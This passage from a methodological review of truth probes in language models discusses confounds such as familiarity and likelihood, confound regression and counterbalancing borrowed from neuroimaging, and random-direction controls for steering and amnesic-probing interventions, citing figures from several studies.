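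Truth can also be confounded with familiarity. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements while keeping their meaning, by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, changing the word order or translating them. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model finds the successive words of a text improbable:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it).

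Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered dataset, so a probe's failure to transfer could not explain a lower score. On simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, and their scores fell as perplexity rose. The same pattern appeared in four model families, and it held even when the researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly. Translation into French and Spanish was an exception, because it lowered scores sharply without raising perplexity.

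Haller and colleagues conclude that how models represent truth depends on a statement's resemblance to their training text. But the scores would also fall if the probes had partly detected familiarity. True statements are often closer to the training text than false ones, and typing errors make both unfamiliar. Comparing the perplexity of true and false statements before the changes, and testing the probes on true statements with high perplexity and false statements with low perplexity, would help to decide between these explanations.

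Negation did not lower the scores of the retrained nonlinear probes, and Haller and colleagues take this to mean that Levinstein and Herrmann's failures came from the trained probes, not the model's representations. However, negation can't separate truth from a property that goes with it if the probe is retrained on negated statements alone. Among those statements, "the city and the country belong together" predicts falsehood perfectly, so a new probe can use the same property with the sign reversed. Training on affirmative and negated statements together, as Marks and Tegmark recommended, avoids this.

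### Counterbalancing and regressing out a confound

Neuroscientists call a rival property of this kind a confound, and they control for it by either balancing the data or subtracting the confound's estimated effect. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2019) compares the two approaches in simulations and in an attempt to decode gender from brain scans, where the confound was brain size, which is larger on average in men.

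Post hoc counterbalancing discards data until the confound no longer predicts the label. Suppose a truth dataset has 450 likely and 50 unlikely true statements, and 50 likely and 450 unlikely false ones. Keeping 50 of each kind makes truth independent of likelihood, but leaves only 200 of the 1,000 statements. Snoek and colleagues found that this method made decoding accuracy too high, because the discarded samples tended to be ones the classifier would have got wrong.

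Confound regression keeps all the data. The researcher predicts each number in the activation from the confound, subtracts the prediction and trains the probe on what is left. When Snoek and colleagues ran the regression once on the whole dataset before cross-validation, accuracy was too low and sometimes significantly below chance. The extreme case, in which the confound coincides with the labels, shows why. The regression subtracts each class's average, so both classes have the same average over the whole dataset. A difference-in-means probe then points the wrong way for the statements left out, as in the earlier derivation of below-chance scores.

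The bias disappeared when they estimated the regression on each fold's training data and applied the same coefficients to the test data. They recommended this version because it was the only method they tested that appeared to control for confounds properly.

Regressing out likelihood can also remove some of the truth signal, because the facts a model encodes partly determine the likelihoods it assigns. A model that encodes where Paris is will assign a higher likelihood to "Paris is in France" than to "Paris is in Peru". Regression also removes only the relation it assumes, usually a linear one, and a probe can use whatever remains. If truth and the confound coincide completely, neither method helps, because counterbalancing leaves no data and regression leaves no difference between the classes.

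Truth-probe researchers can write new statements for the cells where truth and the confound conflict, so that the dataset is balanced from the start. This is better than discarding data, but neuroscientists often cannot do it. Balancing the dataset this way requires measuring the confound. A model's own probabilities give a measure of likelihood, but measuring common belief may require a survey.

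### Two readings of successful transfer

When a probe trained on one topic works on another, the model may represent truth the same way in both, or the probe may be detecting another property that accompanies truth in both. If the probe detects only that other property, then apart from random errors, it can't classify statements correctly more often than the property matches truth. Marks and Tegmark's probe, trained on comparisons of numbers, classified 97 percent of Spanish translations correctly. A property that matched truth on only 80 percent of those translations could not explain this accuracy by itself, but one that matched on 99 percent could.

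Transfer is stronger evidence when the two datasets share few plausible confounds. At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues' probe trained on equations with a single operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and combined statements about cities. It must have scored at least 0.88 on the negated statements, even if it was perfect on the other two kinds. A probe that detected only whether two things belong together, such as the two sides of an equation or a city and its country, would have ranked the negated statements in reverse, so this confound is unlikely to explain the result. The probe could still have detected common belief, since people believe correct sums as well as correct locations.

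Common misconceptions could help distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects common belief. A researcher could train a probe on simple facts and test it, without retraining, on pairs of answers in which the popular one is false. A truth probe should score above 50 percent, and a probe that detects common belief should score below it. Training on the misconceptions would weaken the test, because a probe could learn that unpopular answers are usually right.

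## Random controls for interventions

A probe can read truth from a model's activations even if the model never uses truth to produce its answers. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher changes the activations along the probe's direction and measures the effect on the output. But a large enough change in almost any direction can alter the output, so the size of the effect means little without a baseline.

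### Decodable but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on ordinary sentences. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the networks started from random embeddings, probe accuracy fell to between 60 and 64 percent, but was again about the same whether or not tense varied in training.

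A second experiment used strings of letters instead of language. Networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe detected it well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well and kept less information about the "c", so spare capacity may partly explain the probe's success.

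A model can encode truth along a probe's direction without that information affecting its answers. A later component that multiplies the activation h by its own weights v responds only to v · h, so the information has no effect if the probe's direction is at right angles to every such v.

Ritchie and colleagues make the same argument about brains. They reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference from "we can decode it" to "the brain represents it", because linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" and will use any difference between two conditions. The example of motion in the primary visual cortex showed that successful decoding is a poor guide to what an area represents. Failed decoding is also a poor guide. Single-cell recordings show that some areas of the macaque brain strongly represent the identity of faces, but a classifier could not decode identity from scans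 of those areas.

Behaviour gives some evidence of whether the brain uses the information a decoder finds. In another study, the category of a shape could be decoded from two visual areas, but only one area's decoding depended on whether the person answered correctly. A researcher could likewise compare a truth probe's scores on questions the model gets right and wrong. Ritchie and colleagues consider such evidence insufficient, because an area may carry information that only correlates with what the brain uses. Neuroscientists can rarely test this by changing a pattern of brain activity, but anyone with a model's weights can change its activations.

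### Adding a direction and removing it

In the first kind of intervention, the researcher runs the model on a statement, stops at the chosen layer and token, adds a multiple of the direction, and lets the later layers continue from the changed activation:

h′ = h + αw.

The second kind removes whatever the activation has along the direction, leaving the average value m:

h′ = h − [w · (h − m) / (w · w)] w.

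In the two-number example from the start, w was (2, 0) and m was (2, 1). For the activation (2.5, 4), adding w once gives (4.5, 4). Removing the component along w gives (2, 4), which makes the probe's score zero.

To measure the effect, Marks and Tegmark ended each prompt with "This statement is:" and recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They then expressed the change as a share of the normal gap between true and false statements:

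effect = (false statements after the shift − false statements before) / (true statements − false statements before).

If the difference in probability averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The reverse experiment subtracted the direction from true statements.

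They tested the directions on Spanish translations, which none of the probes had seen in training:

| Training data | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities and neg_cities | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| cities and neg_cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| cities and neg_cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
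| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

Accuracy predicted causal effect poorly. The truth probes classified the translations about equally well, but in the smaller model the difference-in-means direction had a much larger effect than the other probes' directions.

Part of that gap may come from the length of the shifts. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gives the same probe score as the average true statement. If δ is the difference between the two class averages and φ is the angle between δ and the probe's direction, the shift has length |δ| cos φ. The difference-in-means shift therefore has length |δ|, while the shift for a logistic regression direction with cos φ = 0.4 is only 40 percent as long. In 4,096 dimensions,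 a random direction scaled this way would typically have a length of about 1 percent of |δ|, which would make it useless as a control. Random vectors need to be scaled to the same length as the probe's shift, regardless of how they change the probe's score.

Schouten and colleagues did use vectors of equal length. They gave Llama-2-13B a premise followed by a claim, moved the premise's activations towards "false", and used the same probe to score the claim. Claims that the premise supported became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and claims that it contradicted became more probable. A general drift of later activations along the probe's direction would have moved both kinds of claim the same way. Logistic regression again had a smaller effect than difference-in-means, so length cannot fully explain the difference between them. But they compared only probe directions. A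 random vector of the same length would have shown how much any disturbance of the premise changes the claim's score.

### The random direction in inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues did test random directions. They chose the attention heads whose probes were most accurate and shifted those heads' outputs every time LLaMA-7B generated a token. Each shift was α standard deviations long, measured along the direction in question. They scored the model's answers to questions that invite misconceptions by multiplying the share that were true by the share that were informative, since a model can avoid falsehood by always replying "I have no comment". They also measured the disturbance to the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text, using the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes:

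| Direction | Best α | True and informative | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The random direction did almost nothing for truthfulness, but it also disturbed the model less than a tenth as much as the difference-in-means direction. Using the same α for both did not make the shifts equally long, because activations may vary much more along one direction than another. Li and colleagues searched for the best α separately for each direction, so they would have found a stronger random shift if one in the range they tried had helped. Random shifts are therefore unlikely to improve answers. The comparison is weaker evidence that the difference-in-means direction works because of truth, since other directions with equally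 large variation might also change the answers. To test this, a researcher could lengthen the random vectors until they produce the same KL divergence as the difference-in-means direction, then compare truthfulness. The table also gives only one score for random directions, with no spread, so readers can't calculate a p-value from it.

### Why an isotropic random vector is a weak null

The usual control is an isotropic random vector, one that is equally likely to point in any direction, scaled to the length of the probe's shift. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 10 in ten of them and 0.1 in the other 990. The probe's shift has length 10 and lies within the ten active dimensions. An isotropic vector of length 10 spreads its squared length evenly, so the active dimensions get 10/1,000 of it:

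length in the active dimensions = √(100 × 10/1,000) = 1.

If the later layers respond mainly to the active dimensions, this control has only a tenth of the effect of the probe's shift. Any vector within those ten dimensions would have a larger effect than the control, including one that tracks the statement's topic or length.

A fairer control draws random vectors with the same covariance as the activations and rescales them to length 10. In the example, the active dimensions account for 1,000 of the total variance of about 1,010, so the part of a typical vector that lies in those dimensions has a length of 9.95. One way to draw such vectors is to multiply each centred activation by an independent random number from a normal distribution and add up the results. Another is to shuffle the labels and recompute the difference in means, which gives nearly the same distribution and also repeats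 the probe's training. If truth accounts for much of the variance, many of these vectors will contain some of the truth direction, and the test will miss real effects. Subtracting each class's average from its activations before drawing the vectors avoids this.

In the running example, suppose adding the probe's direction raises the average probability of "true" on the held-out statements from 0.48 to 0.61. None of 199 isotropic vectors of the same length raises it as much, so p = 1/200, or 0.005. If 30 of 199 covariance-matched vectors raise it at least as much, then p = 31/200, or about 0.16. The probe's direction affects this probability more than a typical direction in the space does, but perhaps no more than other directions along which statements differ.

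As with random directions used as classifiers, the average effect of small random shifts is uninformative, so the researcher needs the spread.

### Removing random dimensions

The standard control for removal experiments is to remove the same number of directions chosen at random. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no classifier did more than one point better than always guessing the most common class. They then compared how well BERT could still predict words with how well it could after they removed random directions instead.

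Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 percent of words correctly when it could see them. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags took 264 directions and lowered accuracy to 62 percent, while removing 264 random directions left it at 90. The results were different for the starts and ends of phrases. Probes detected phrase starts with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for guessing the most common class, but removing this information raised word prediction accuracy very slightly. When the words were masked, as they are in much of BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts or ends lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than random removal did. A property can therefore appear unused in one setting and slightly useful in another. Across the six properties they tested, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, though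 six properties are too few to establish that there is none.

The repeated removal is blunt. For grammatical relations between words it took out 738 directions from activations with 768 numbers, and random removal on that scale left only 12 percent accuracy. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average and the average of the rest. LEACE is designed to remove all linear information about the property while changing the activations as little as possible. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after targeted removal, then after random removal of the same number of directions:

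| Method | Grammatical relations | Fine part-of-speech tags | Coarse part-of-speech tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated removal | 9% / 5% | 15% / 5% | 73% / 90% |
| Mean projection | 79% / 94% | 65% / 94% | 87% / 94% |
| LEACE | 87% / 94% | 71% / 94% | 90% / 94% |

With repeated removal, random directions did more damage than the targeted ones in two of the three cases, so this method gave no evidence that BERT used the properties in those two cases. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy returned to about 97 percent after either of these two methods, which suggests that they had removed little else that mattered.

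However, their random baseline is weak because isotropic random directions can contain much less variance than the directions being tested. Removing 41 random directions out of 768 removes about 5 percent of the variance on average, while 41 directions between class averages may contain far more. The problem is worse for truth, because researchers often remove only one direction. One random direction out of 4,096 contains about 0.02 percent of the variance on average, so removing it will have almost no effect, and nearly any meaningful direction will pass the test. Removing a principal component with about as much variance as the probe direction, or a direction fitted to shuffled labels, would be a stricter comparison.

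A random control also needs more than one draw. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random dimensions of a model's activations and found that accuracy on an inference task varied widely between draws. With as few as three dimensions, accuracy could match the full model's or fall far below it. A researcher who draws an unusually damaging set of random directions could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property.

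### Rival directions and unrelated outputs

A random vector has no meaning, so a truth direction that has a larger effect than a random vector may still not owe that effect to truth. Testing this requires a comparison with the direction of a rival property. Marks and Tegmark's most revealing control is a direction for likely text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it achieved 0.70 of the full effect in making the model treat false statements as true, compared with 0.85 for the best truth direction.

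They suggest this happened because truth and likelihood almost coincide in the Spanish translations, with a correlation of 0.95 according to the 70-billion-parameter model's own probabilities. In the negated translations, the correlation is −0.89. Adding likelihood to a false negated statement should move it further from the true ones, so repeating the intervention on the negated translations would separate the two explanations much better.

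The direction might also promote the word "TRUE" regardless of the statement. To check, the researcher can ask the model to answer "A" for false and "B" for true, or apply the shift while the model copies "TRUE" or "FALSE" from the prompt. A truth direction should still change the model's answers when they are "A" and "B", and should have little effect on copying. Marks and Tegmark reduced this risk by shifting only the activations at the end of the statement, because those at the last position before the answer translate directly into words such as "true" and "TRUE".

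Measuring an intervention's effect on unrelated text also helps test whether it changes only truthfulness. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the difference-in-means shift raised the model's prediction loss on web text from 2.16 to 2.41, so it was not affecting truthfulness alone.

### Effects without use, and use without effects

An intervention can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, and the model's answer depends on it alone. A probe with direction (1, 1) classifies every statement correctly. Adding (2, 2) to a false statement's activation turns (−1, 0) into (1, 2), which changes the answer even though the model never uses the first number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Makelov and colleagues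 that found illusions of this kind in real models, where replacing part of an activation switched on an alternative pathway.

Adding the difference in means, (2, 0), exposes the problem because it has no effect on the answer, whereas removing the direction (1, 1) doesn't expose it because that also changes the second number. Covariance-matched random vectors change only the first number, so the probe's direction looks special beside them. Isotropic random vectors also change the second number, which shows that the output is sensitive to it. Researchers therefore have reason to report both.

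An intervention that removes truth information at one position can have no effect even if the model uses that information. Suppose the model stores the truth of a statement as 1 or −1 at both its last word and its full stop, and answers "true" when the sum is positive. Removing the value at the full stop halves the sum but keeps its sign, so every answer stays the same. If the value is removed at both positions, the sum is 0 for every statement and the answer no longer depends on truth. In real networks, later components can also compensate for a disabled one, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect.

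Ravichander and colleagues argued that if a model still does its task after a researcher removes a property, it doesn't need that property. If the model stores the property redundantly, this conclusion holds only if the researcher has removed it everywhere the model could read it, including any nonlinear form that a linear method leaves behind. Training a new probe at every later layer and position after the removal shows whether the information has survived or returned. Recording the model's output probabilities also helps, because removing one of two copies of the information may lower the model's confidence without changing its answer.
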